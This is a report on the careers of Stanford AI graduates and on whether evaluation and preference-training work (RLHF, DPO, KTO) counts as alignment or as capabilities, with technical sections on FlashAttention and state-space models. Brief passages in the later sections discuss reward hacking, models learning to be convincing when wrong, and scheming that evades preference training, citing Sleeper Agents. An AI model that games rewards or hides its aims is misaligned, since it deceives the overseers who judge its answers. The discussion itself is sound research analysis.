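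### Testing a product and testing for danger

Product and safety evaluations use similar tools for different purposes. A product team mostly cares about averages. If an assistant gives terrible answers to five of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, its win rate hardly changes. A safety tester would want to know what those five answers were and how many more there would be in a hundred million conversations.

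Product tests and safety tests also differ in which errors matter most. If a model has seen the questions before, its score on a product test comes out too high, and the model looks better than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same leak would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe error. The serious error there is a score that is too low, perhaps because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave up too early. So a product tester can reasonably use one standard prompt for every model, as HELM does, while a safety tester should keep trying new prompts until one brings out the dangerous ability.

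Some tests serve both purposes. BountyBench measures how well AI agents attack and defend systems, because an agent that can find security holes is useful to a system's owner and to anyone attacking it.

### Braden Hancock at Meta

Hancock spent four years at the Stanford AI Lab, Facebook and Google working on faster ways to label training data, according to Snorkel AI's *Braden Hancock*. Machine learning systems used to need people to label every example by hand. In the Stanford approach, experts instead write rules of thumb that software applies to large amounts of data. Snorkel AI came out of this research in July 2020, with Hancock among its founders and Ré on its board, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem*.

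He joined Meta in 2024. That December, Hazy Research described him as leading a central organisation responsible for evaluation strategy, development, tools and execution for all Meta's generative foundation models, such as Llama. His role counts as mixed because the group probably does some safety testing, though the description doesn't mention any, while a central evaluation team's main job is usually to tell developers whether the next model is better than the last.

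The evidence is also two years old, and Meta has since reorganised its AI work substantially. Snorkel AI's page is even older, because it still lists him as head of technology. It gives his bachelor's degree but no doctorate, so he is not counted.

### Jacob Steinhardt and Transluce

Steinhardt has worked on both kinds of evaluation. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from the nonprofit AI safety lab LawZero, credits him with designing MMLU, a set of exam-style questions that became the most common test of what models know and is one of the ten scenarios in HELM-lite. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research plan for the field. He was one of Liang's students and co-founded Transluce in October 2024, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt*.

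Transluce concentrates on how models behave once people are using them, and one of its projects deals with behaviour too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model does something alarming in one of every 100,000 conversations, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing, but the behaviour would occur thousands of times in hundreds of millions of conversations. According to Transluce's description on *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page run by the maths video channel 3Blue1Brown, a researcher describes the behaviour in ordinary language, and the method calculates a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the model's answers fit the description.

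A lower bound is good for raising an alarm, because the true rate is at least that high. It can't show that a model is safe, because a low figure may only mean that the search went badly. A lower bound is therefore more useful to an outside critic than to a company deciding whether a release is acceptable.

The search often relies on other models. Steinhardt told Schmidt Sciences, in *Community Perspective*, that language models are good at reading large numbers of AI dialogues and finding "patterns that perhaps shouldn't be there". In 2025 he, Liang and Hashimoto co-wrote *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* with its first author, Xiang Lisa Li, who published several other papers with Liang and Hashimoto. So Transluce still has close ties to the groups where Steinhardt trained.

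Governments have begun to rely on this work. In a 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer*, Transluce calls itself the main developer of evaluations of harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules on general-purpose AI models. Transluce has also advertised for an *AI Behavior Engineer* to work directly with policymakers, civil society groups and frontier labs.

Working with the labs makes Transluce better informed but could make it less independent. Earned revenue provides about 20% of its funding. In an appeal for donors, Transluce wrote that donations would subsidise public service work, so that it could put the public interest first when commercial incentives pointed elsewhere. Donations would also help it grow faster and give it time to turn its revenue-earning work into a sustainable business, so the risk to its independence may grow.

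### Rishi Bommasani and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Bommasani helped lead HELM during his doctorate under Liang and Jurafsky. In the Stanford HAI interview *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, he described moving from building and evaluating AI towards policy questions. According to his own page, he was lead author of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and an independent chair for the European Union's code of practice for general AI models.

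Bommasani's best-known evaluation since HELM scores companies instead of models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), on which he is last author, rates 13 developers on a 100-point scale for how much they publish about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The team asked companies to submit reports, collected the information itself for the six that didn't, and let companies respond before it settled the scores.

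IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

Some of that fall comes from changes in the method. The team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score much higher, and in 2024 every company had written one. But Meta submitted a report in 2025 and still lost 29 points, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing the energy use and emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024. The decline seems real, but smaller than the headline figures.

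The most important finding for people who rely on the companies' test scores is that none of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Many publish plenty of results but too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Evaluation groups like the one Hancock led may have this information, but the public mostly doesn't.

Kevin Klyman, who shares equal credit for the Index's 2025 edition with Wan, Bommasani and one other author, moved from scrutinising companies to working for one when he took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already settled the scores. He stopped working on the project, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions separately.

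Stanford HAI's *Rishi Bommasani* lists him as a senior research scholar, so he remains outside both safety counts.

### Safety testing inside the labs

Bowman is the only graduate in the count who clearly tests a frontier lab's own models for danger, through alignment assessments at Anthropic. The records don't place any of the others in such a job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but this is weak evidence that there are no others, because the records rarely name teams.

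Outsiders can only partly make up for what the labs don't publish. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let independent evaluators test a model before its release, so groups like Transluce often have to wait until it is public. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Bommasani, Liang and more than 30 other researchers called for better ways for outsiders to report the flaws they find.

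## Is training models on human preferences alignment work or capabilities work?

Tests like AlpacaEval mostly measure the results of post-training, and some of the Stanford students who built such tests also worked on post-training itself, usually on preference training. So far the wide count includes no one on the basis of preference training, but whether it is alignment or product development affects how to classify some of the graduates who went to AI labs.

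People on both sides of this argument can cite the same 2022 paper, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at continuing text but often ignored instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other stories that someone might write. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human judgements to train the model to do what people asked.

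Long Ouyang is listed first among the paper's primary authors, though Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team. CoCoLab lists Ouyang as a former graduate student and postdoc.

The method has three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
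3. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusted the model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

Researchers call training models on human preferences reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

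InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results on harm were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but about the same number when it didn't. When the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on either of the standard tests the team used.

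### Deriving direct preference optimization

The reinforcement learning step is the hardest part of RLHF to run because developers have to train several models, generate new answers throughout training and keep an unstable algorithm under control. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed a method that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell contributed equally as students, and their co-authors were the Stanford professors Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn.

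The derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn high rewards without changing the model too much. The reference model is the model before preference training. For any answer to a prompt, the log-ratio measures how much training has changed the answer's probability:

log-ratio = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the reference model)

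It is zero for an answer whose probability hasn't changed, positive for one that has become more likely, and negative for one that has become less likely. The goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over the answers the model gives:

reward − β × log-ratio

The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Earlier researchers had already worked out which model does best at this. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

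best probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to that prompt add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. If β is 1, the best model gives the better answer 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, because a smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

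With real text, calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by turning the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

reward = β × log-ratio + β × log Z

They then used a standard assumption about human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

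chance of choosing the preferred answer = σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

Here σ is the logistic function, which AlpacaEval's length correction also uses. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it disappears in the subtraction. Only the two log-ratios are left. Training should make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of that chance:

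loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are 2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model in training is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The log-ratios differ by 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, the model in effect predicts a 57.4% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer, and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554.

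Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the predicted chance was 50% and the loss was 0.693. If training widened the difference between the log-ratios from 3 to 30, the predicted chance would rise to 95.3% and the loss would fall to 0.049.

Each pair of answers also affects the model less as the prediction improves, because the pair's weight is proportional to the predicted chance of a wrong choice. In this example, that chance starts at 0.5, drops to 0.426 and would reach 0.047 at a difference of 30. When the team removed this weighting, the model could break down and produce poor text.

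DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, because β times the log-ratio serves as the reward. Anyone with paired answers can run it as ordinary supervised training.

### How well DPO worked

In its cleanest experiment, the team trained a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and an exact measure of success. DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the reference model, even when PPO learned directly from the classifier rather than from an estimated reward.

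In the second experiment, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. DPO won 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best setting. The same models then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. Both lost most of these comparisons, but DPO still did better, winning 36% to PPO's 26%.

For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations between people and an assistant. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the ones people had preferred in the collection. The experiment lacked a good comparison with PPO, however. The researchers tried a publicly available model that someone else had trained with PPO, but couldn't find any setting at which it beat the base model. They instead compared DPO with a slower method, which writes 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest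 predicted reward, and DPO did about as well.

Since GPT-4 had judged most of the results, the team also asked people to compare some of the summaries. The table shows how often each method beat PPO at its best setting, according to three judges:

| Judge | DPO | Model before preference training | PPO with more random wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary was better | 47% | 27% | 13% |
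| GPT-4, asked to consider conciseness too | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 would have ranked DPO slightly behind PPO, because it favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The main results use the other prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4's judgments matched people's 67% of the time on the DPO comparison, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

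### Later findings on its limits

Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters, and didn't know how DPO would behave on much larger ones. They also noticed a slight drop in performance late in the dialogue training, and wondered whether it was over-optimisation, where a model keeps improving by the measure it trains on while its answers get worse by the standard people care about.

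DPO was also harder to use than the first results suggested. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, and that they needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Openly available models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then led to much further research.

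One weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as 2 and −1, even though in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely than before training. A model can therefore lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability goes to other answers that nobody judged.

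Slides from the RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, list several remedies that developers have added to DPO, including corrections for answer length. They also describe a 2025 experiment on the data DPO needs. The student model scored 76.0% on school maths problems before this training. The researchers paired answers from a model that scored 75.7% with answers from one that scored 44.4%, always marking the better model's answer as preferred. Training the student to imitate the better model's answers lowered its score to 70.3%, and imitating the weaker model's lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%, higher than either of the models that supplied the answers.

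The researchers concluded that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is, which is encouraging for anyone who doesn't have excellent data. "Preference" has also become a loose name for what DPO learns from, because the preferred answers here were simply the stronger model's and the gain was in mathematics.

### AlpacaFarm and KTO

Two other Stanford projects tried to make human feedback cheaper. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with language models. Simulating 1,000 judgements cost $6, a fiftieth of the price of paying people. Judgements from a single GPT-4 prompt matched people's 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%), but they varied less than people's, which made the simulator's results about over-optimisation misleading. The team therefore created 13 simulated judges,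 using different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

This noisier version did reproduce over-optimisation. It also ranked training methods in nearly the same order as an experiment with human feedback, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the models the team had trained itself. When people supplied the feedback and judged the answers, PPO raised a small model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%. Researchers without much money could now study how preference training goes wrong, and companies could do the same to build better assistants for less money.

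*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, like the thumbs-up button in a chatbot, instead of pairs of answers. Such labels are much easier to collect than comparisons. Kawin Ethayarajh was at Stanford and interning at Contextual AI, and Dan Jurafsky was a co-author.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains, so with the typical values Tversky and Kahneman measured in 1992, losing $100 feels about as bad as winning $250 feels good. KTO uses a similar but smoother curve, with separate weights for good and bad answers. It compares each answer with what the model would normally produce, whereas DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one.

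KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, despite having less information about each answer, and could match it with up to 90% fewer good examples. But in the same paper's comparison of older methods, preference training added almost nothing to imitation training for models of up to 7 billion parameters. A crude version of PPO, which gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspected that the shape of the loss matters more than a carefully learned reward, and warned that no single loss is best in every setting.

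### Why it might be alignment

InstructGPT fits the definition of alignment almost exactly, since the team set out to make a model do what its users intended. It was also a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Several proposals for controlling AI systems with greater than human abilities depend on RLHF, which earlier researchers had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang had worked on one of the harder cases, summarizing books, a task that people find difficult to check. The bibliography *Long Ouyang* includes *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) and *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

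Ouyang and colleagues also argued that companies won't use a safety method unless it is cheap. They worried about an "alignment tax", meaning any loss of ability from making a model better behaved. RLHF at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. The final training stages of the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

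They also saw practical value in working on current models. Alignment research had mostly been theoretical or confined to small experiments, and working with real customers quickly showed them which techniques failed. They accepted that this work wouldn't directly reveal problems that appear only in systems more capable than people.

Some of OpenAI's staff still describe training on human preferences as alignment work. The job advertisement *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training* (2025) is for an OpenAI team that develops RLHF and aims to "drive progress in model alignment".

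### Why it might be product work

InstructGPT's best-known result is also the best reason to doubt that the work was mainly about safety. People preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times its size, which makes RLHF an extremely cheap way to improve a product. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, and a company with no interest in safety would have concluded the same.

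The method also makes a model serve particular people. Chris Potts objected to Bowman that "alignment" leaves open whose wishes a system should follow. For InstructGPT, the answer is fairly precise. The model learned from about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time, from the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and from the customers who supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a website as long as possible, which those people might not want. They thought the greatest limitation of their models was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

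OpenAI now describes most post-training in commercial terms. According to its undated job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, the team prepares models for ChatGPT and outside developers, and works closely with product teams. Its duties include making the models safe, efficient and reliable. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes a team that decides what the next AI agents should be able to do, in areas such as coding and using a computer, and trains them to do it.

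Researchers outside OpenAI also emphasize usefulness. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, defines post-training as a set of techniques for making language models "more useful for downstream tasks". He counts preference training as one of three main methods, alongside imitation training and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The teachers of CS224R (2026), a Stanford course, likewise present preference training as one part of "The Art of Post-Training".

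Ten days after that talk, Lambert (2026) wrote in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that in 18 months post-training had gone from a fairly light process to "the core lever of frontier model progress". If that is right, many of the people who do it must be doing capabilities work. But he also listed character training, which shapes a model's personality, among neglected research subjects, and asked how it affects safety and trust.

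### What such training fixed, and what it didn't

Preference training can only correct faults that the judges notice. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of questioning the premise. It also hedged too much on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors who judged its answers to reward humility.

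This problem becomes more serious as models do harder work. A person comparing two short summaries can read both, but someone comparing two long mathematical arguments may choose the more convincing one. A model could then learn to be convincing when it is wrong. How far someone sees preference training as a solution to alignment therefore depends largely on whether they expect human judges, with or without help from AI systems, to keep judging accurately as the work gets harder.

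However, better rewards can make a model more honest. According to TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), which summarises an interview with an OpenAI researcher, OpenAI rebuilt its post-training methods after an early version of GPT-5 failed to meet its standards. The new reward penalised false statements. GPT-5 was more honest about what it didn't know than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and did much less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

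The same rebuilding improved GPT-5's abilities as much as using ten times the computing power for its initial training would have. It made the model both more honest and far more capable, so we can't tell from the results of post-training whether it is alignment or capabilities work. Penalising false statements is also different from asking people which answer they like, and it worked partly because it corrected a reward that had encouraged confident guessing.

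Researchers have used preference training itself to reduce false statements. *KTO* addressed general quality, but *MR-Align* (2025) builds on its method to make reasoning models more factual. KTO suits this sort of data because it still works when good examples far outnumber bad ones, or the reverse.

OpenAI nevertheless has a separate Alignment team that studies the faults that remain. An undated advertisement for the team describes research on "model confessions", in which a model answers a question and then reports honestly on what was wrong with the answer. The faults include made-up facts, ignored instructions, reward hacking and scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). OpenAI was already trying to reduce the first two with InstructGPT in 2022. Scheming is harder to correct with preference training, because a model that hides its aims can still give answers that judges like. Safety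 training had a similar weakness in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments.

Preference training has become a smaller part of post-training. In 2023, developers argued over whether to use PPO or DPO. By December 2025, according to *State of Post-Training*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, attention had moved to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. McGrath considered training on such rewards closely related to RLHF, differing mainly in the data, and thought progress now came mostly from better data and more trustworthy rewards.

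When a program can check a model's answers, training doesn't have to rely on a fallible judge. But nobody can write a program that decides whether advice to a grieving person was kind, so preference training will probably remain necessary for much of an assistant's behaviour.

### Classifying the people who did it

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that companies commonly train models on human data, but usually to make a product work well for one purpose, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. By this standard, whether such training counts as alignment work depends on its purpose, even when the code is identical.

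A team's purpose is a better guide to classifying a job than its method. A job developing RLHF on an alignment team is a safety role. A job using RLHF to make an assistant more helpful is a mixed role, and post-training that mainly teaches a model to reason or write code is capabilities work. By this test, InstructGPT was safety work and Ouyang would have had a safety role in 2022. He isn't in the count because CoCoLab lists neither a graduation date nor a later employer for him.

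According to Manning, Mitchell finished his doctorate in June 2024 with a dissertation called *From pre-trained language models to useful AI systems*. He then joined OpenAI. *O3 and the Next Leap in Reasoning*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast No Priors, introduced him as one of "two of the minds" behind o3 and covered reasoning, reinforcement learning and the use of tools. On that evidence he was doing capabilities work in 2025, so the wide count stays at six, though counting all post-training as alignment would make it seven.

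Yann Dubois was a doctoral student of Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto before he joined OpenAI. The MAD Podcast's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (May 2026) describes him as co-lead of the company's Post-training Frontiers team, which was responsible for post-training its reasoning models, including GPT-5.5. This is probably the most senior post-training job that any of these researchers has made public. It is closer to capabilities work than to a mixed role, because the team's task is to extend reinforcement learning from maths and coding competitions to ordinary work. A reader who gives more weight to OpenAI's promise that post-training keeps its models safe could reasonably disagree.

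The count omits some of Liang's students, including Dubois. If he completed his Stanford doctorate, including him would raise the total at frontier labs by one.

Sharma came to language models from robotics. In November 2022, six months before the DPO paper, Imbue's *Archit Sharma, Stanford* (2022) described his research as teaching robots to handle unfamiliar situations without human help. The IRIS Lab now lists him at Google DeepMind. He and Mitchell have kept working with their old lab, and ML Anthology's *Mitchell, Eric* includes a 2026 paper by the two of them, Finn, Hashimoto and others on fitting a model to individual users from a few examples. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that models might adapt to the preferences of different groups, as a partial answer to whose wishes they should follow, and a personalised assistant would also be a more attractive product.

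The IRIS Lab's entry for Rafailov lists him at Thinking Machines but is undated, so he may have moved since. Neither his entry nor Sharma's names a team. Having invented a method of preference training isn't enough to classify either of them as having a mixed role, just as two safety papers weren't enough to count Jesse Mu as a member of an alignment team. Rafailov and Sharma therefore remain among the people at AI labs whose work is unknown.

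## Where did the other graduates go?

Graduates who didn't take safety jobs mostly started companies, became professors or joined frontier labs to build models and products. Their choices varied a lot by adviser. Ré's former students are known for their companies, Jurafsky's usually have university posts, and Finn's were the most likely to join a frontier lab.

### Companies from Ré's lab

By December 2024, 15 of the 31 people on the Hazy Research alumni list had worked for or advised one of three companies. Snorkel AI, which Hancock co-founded, accounted for six of them, including Alex Ratner, its chief executive, and Fred Sala, its chief scientist. Five were at Cartesia, which makes voice models. The other four were connected with Together AI, which runs open AI models for its customers.

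Many of them were also professors. Sala had a lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Ratner was on leave from the University of Washington, and Albert Gu of Cartesia was about to start at Carnegie Mellon. Anyone counting careers by destination has to decide how to classify them.

Karan Goel, Cartesia's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that "a lot of my decisions are driven by the people that I work with". He met his co-founders because they were all doctoral students of Ré, who was also on the founding team.

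### FlashAttention

Tri Dao's route from thesis to company is the best documented. Ermon and Ré supervised his dissertation, *Hardware-aware algorithms for efficient machine learning* (2023). Stanford's record of the dissertation confirms his doctorate, which the lab's alumni list did not. Including him raises the count of graduates from 85 to 86, and the number at frontier labs stays at 16.

Dao's best-known work speeds up attention, the most memory-intensive calculation in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares every token's query with every token's key to get a table of scores. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the weighted average of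 all the values. A text of 1,024 tokens needs more than a million scores, and doubling its length quadruples that number.

Other researchers had tried to save time by skipping or approximating some of the scores, but many of their methods did less arithmetic without running any faster. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued that the main problem was moving data to and from memory, rather than arithmetic. The main memory of an Nvidia A100 chip moves up to 2 terabytes a second. The chip also has 108 processors, each with 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory that is about ten times as fast. Standard software kept writing the whole table of scores to the slower main memory and reading it back.

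FlashAttention avoids this by dividing the table into tiles small enough for the fast memory. The difficulty is that softmax needs a whole row at once:

weight = exp(score − m) ÷ ℓ

Here m is the largest score in the row, and ℓ is the sum of exp(score − m) over the row. FlashAttention keeps running values of m and ℓ and corrects the earlier tiles when m changes. Suppose a row has the scores 1, 2, 3 and 0, and each tile holds two of them:

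1. In the first tile, m is 2 and ℓ is exp(−1) + exp(0), or 1.368.
2. In the second tile, m is 3 and ℓ is exp(0) + exp(−3), or 1.050.
3. The largest score in the whole row is 3, so the first tile's ℓ has to shrink by a factor of exp(2 − 3), which makes it 0.503.
4. The two add up to 1.553, exactly what the full row would give.

A similar correction works on the partly finished output, so the software only has to save that output and the two running values.

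During training, the network also needs the scores a second time, to work out how to adjust itself. FlashAttention calculates them again in the fast memory instead of fetching them from the slow one. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Slow memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
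| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finished almost six times as fast. The paper also proves that no exact method can move fundamentally less data to and from slow memory than FlashAttention does across all sizes of fast memory.

The gain for a whole training run was smaller, because attention is only part of the work. Training the same model took 21.0 days with Hugging Face's software, 11.5 with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 6.9 with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was about 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, which is the fairer comparison because its developers had already optimised it. FlashAttention saved only 2.6 minutes out of 20 compared with Nvidia's record-setting code for BERT.

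Developers can also use the saved time to train on longer texts. A small GPT-2 with a 4,096-token context took 3.6 days to train, compared with 4.7 days for a Megatron-LM version with a 1,024-token context. The longer-context model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 17.5 against 18.2 (lower is better).

### From FlashAttention to Together AI

Dao is now co-founder and chief scientist of Together AI and an assistant professor at Princeton. The company started in 2022, and *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Liang among its academic co-founders. Its new valuation was $8.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026). Customers pay the company to run open models, so faster attention lowers its costs.

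The speed-up depends on the chip, so Dao and his collaborators have had to keep rewriting the method. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the original method at two to three times the speed of standard PyTorch software, with modest gains on older chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply more than twice as fast as the previous generation, but their special units for calculating exponentials are no faster, so softmax, which needs many exponentials, became the slowest step. *FlashAttention-4* (2026) approximates some of these exponentials with a short polynomial on parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle. It ran up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own software. Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques, and the latest version of cuDNN is about as fast.

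Together AI describes FlashAttention as the attention engine of many large, frontier language models. The company has reason to promote its chief scientist's work, but there is outside evidence too. PyTorch based a more flexible attention tool on FlashAttention-4. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) made FlashAttention 7.3% faster on average across 24 test cases, although one of the four types of calculation became 1.5% slower. Stashuk and Yu work at Meta, which, like xAI, gave computing time to the FlashAttention-4 project.

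Dao doesn't list a job at a frontier lab on his own page, but he has probably done as much as almost any graduate to make the labs' models cheaper to train. A count of employers misses this influence. It also misses financial ties, such as those Dao discloses to 15 companies he advises or has invested in, including Cartesia and Thinking Machines.

### State-space models

Cartesia came out of research on an alternative to attention. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, wanted a network that could handle sequences of 10,000 steps or more, where transformers struggle. They started from the state-space model, a pair of equations:

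x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

At time t, the input is u, the output is y, and the state is x, a list of numbers that summarises the input so far. The first equation describes how the state changes, and the second gives the output in terms of the state. A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The state stays the same size however long the input gets, so each new step takes the same amount of computation, whereas a transformer has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

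The weakness is that the influence of earlier inputs fades. If the state is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each step, an input's contribution shrinks to 35% after ten steps and to less than 0.003% after 100. How quickly it fades depends on A, and Gu, Goel and Ré's model, S4, uses a specially structured A that preserves information over long distances.

Gu, Goel and colleagues (2022) explained in *Structured State Spaces* that the simple system behind state-space models underlies two older kinds of network, recurrent and convolutional. This also gives the models a practical advantage, because developers can train them in the convolutional form, which processes a whole sequence in parallel, and then run them in the recurrent form, one step at a time.

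This suits sound well because one second of speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second is a sequence of 16,000 steps, a length S4 was designed to handle. *Beyond text*, a Stanford dissertation, used S4 to generate raw audio one sample at a time, including on a task nobody had solved before. Cartesia started in 2023 and released its first voice model, Sonic, in May 2024. Goel (2024), in *Announcing Sonic*, wrote that the company had begun with state-space models as its "kernel of architectural innovation". By March 2025 Cartesia had raised another $64 million.

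Using little computation per step matters commercially because people notice delays in conversation. One of Together AI's voice customers needed the first 64 tokens of an answer within about 100 milliseconds.

Four Stanford students co-wrote *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*. Gu and Goel went to Cartesia, Dao to Together AI, and Khaled Saab to Google DeepMind. Gu and Dao kept working together, and their 2024 model Mamba became the best-known successor to S4. Dao's group now builds models that combine Mamba with attention.

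### University posts

Ten of Jurafsky's 18 graduates with known jobs work at universities, according to Stanford's page for the lab, but few of them are in ordinary computer science departments. Dora Demszky is in Stanford's school of education, and Eva Portelance is at a business school in Montreal. Peter Henderson divides his time at Princeton between computer science and public affairs.

The linguists account for only half of this. Five of Jurafsky's 12 computer science graduates also took university posts, including Kawin Ethayarajh, who went to Princeton as a postdoctoral fellow after developing KTO. All five could presumably have found industry jobs easily.

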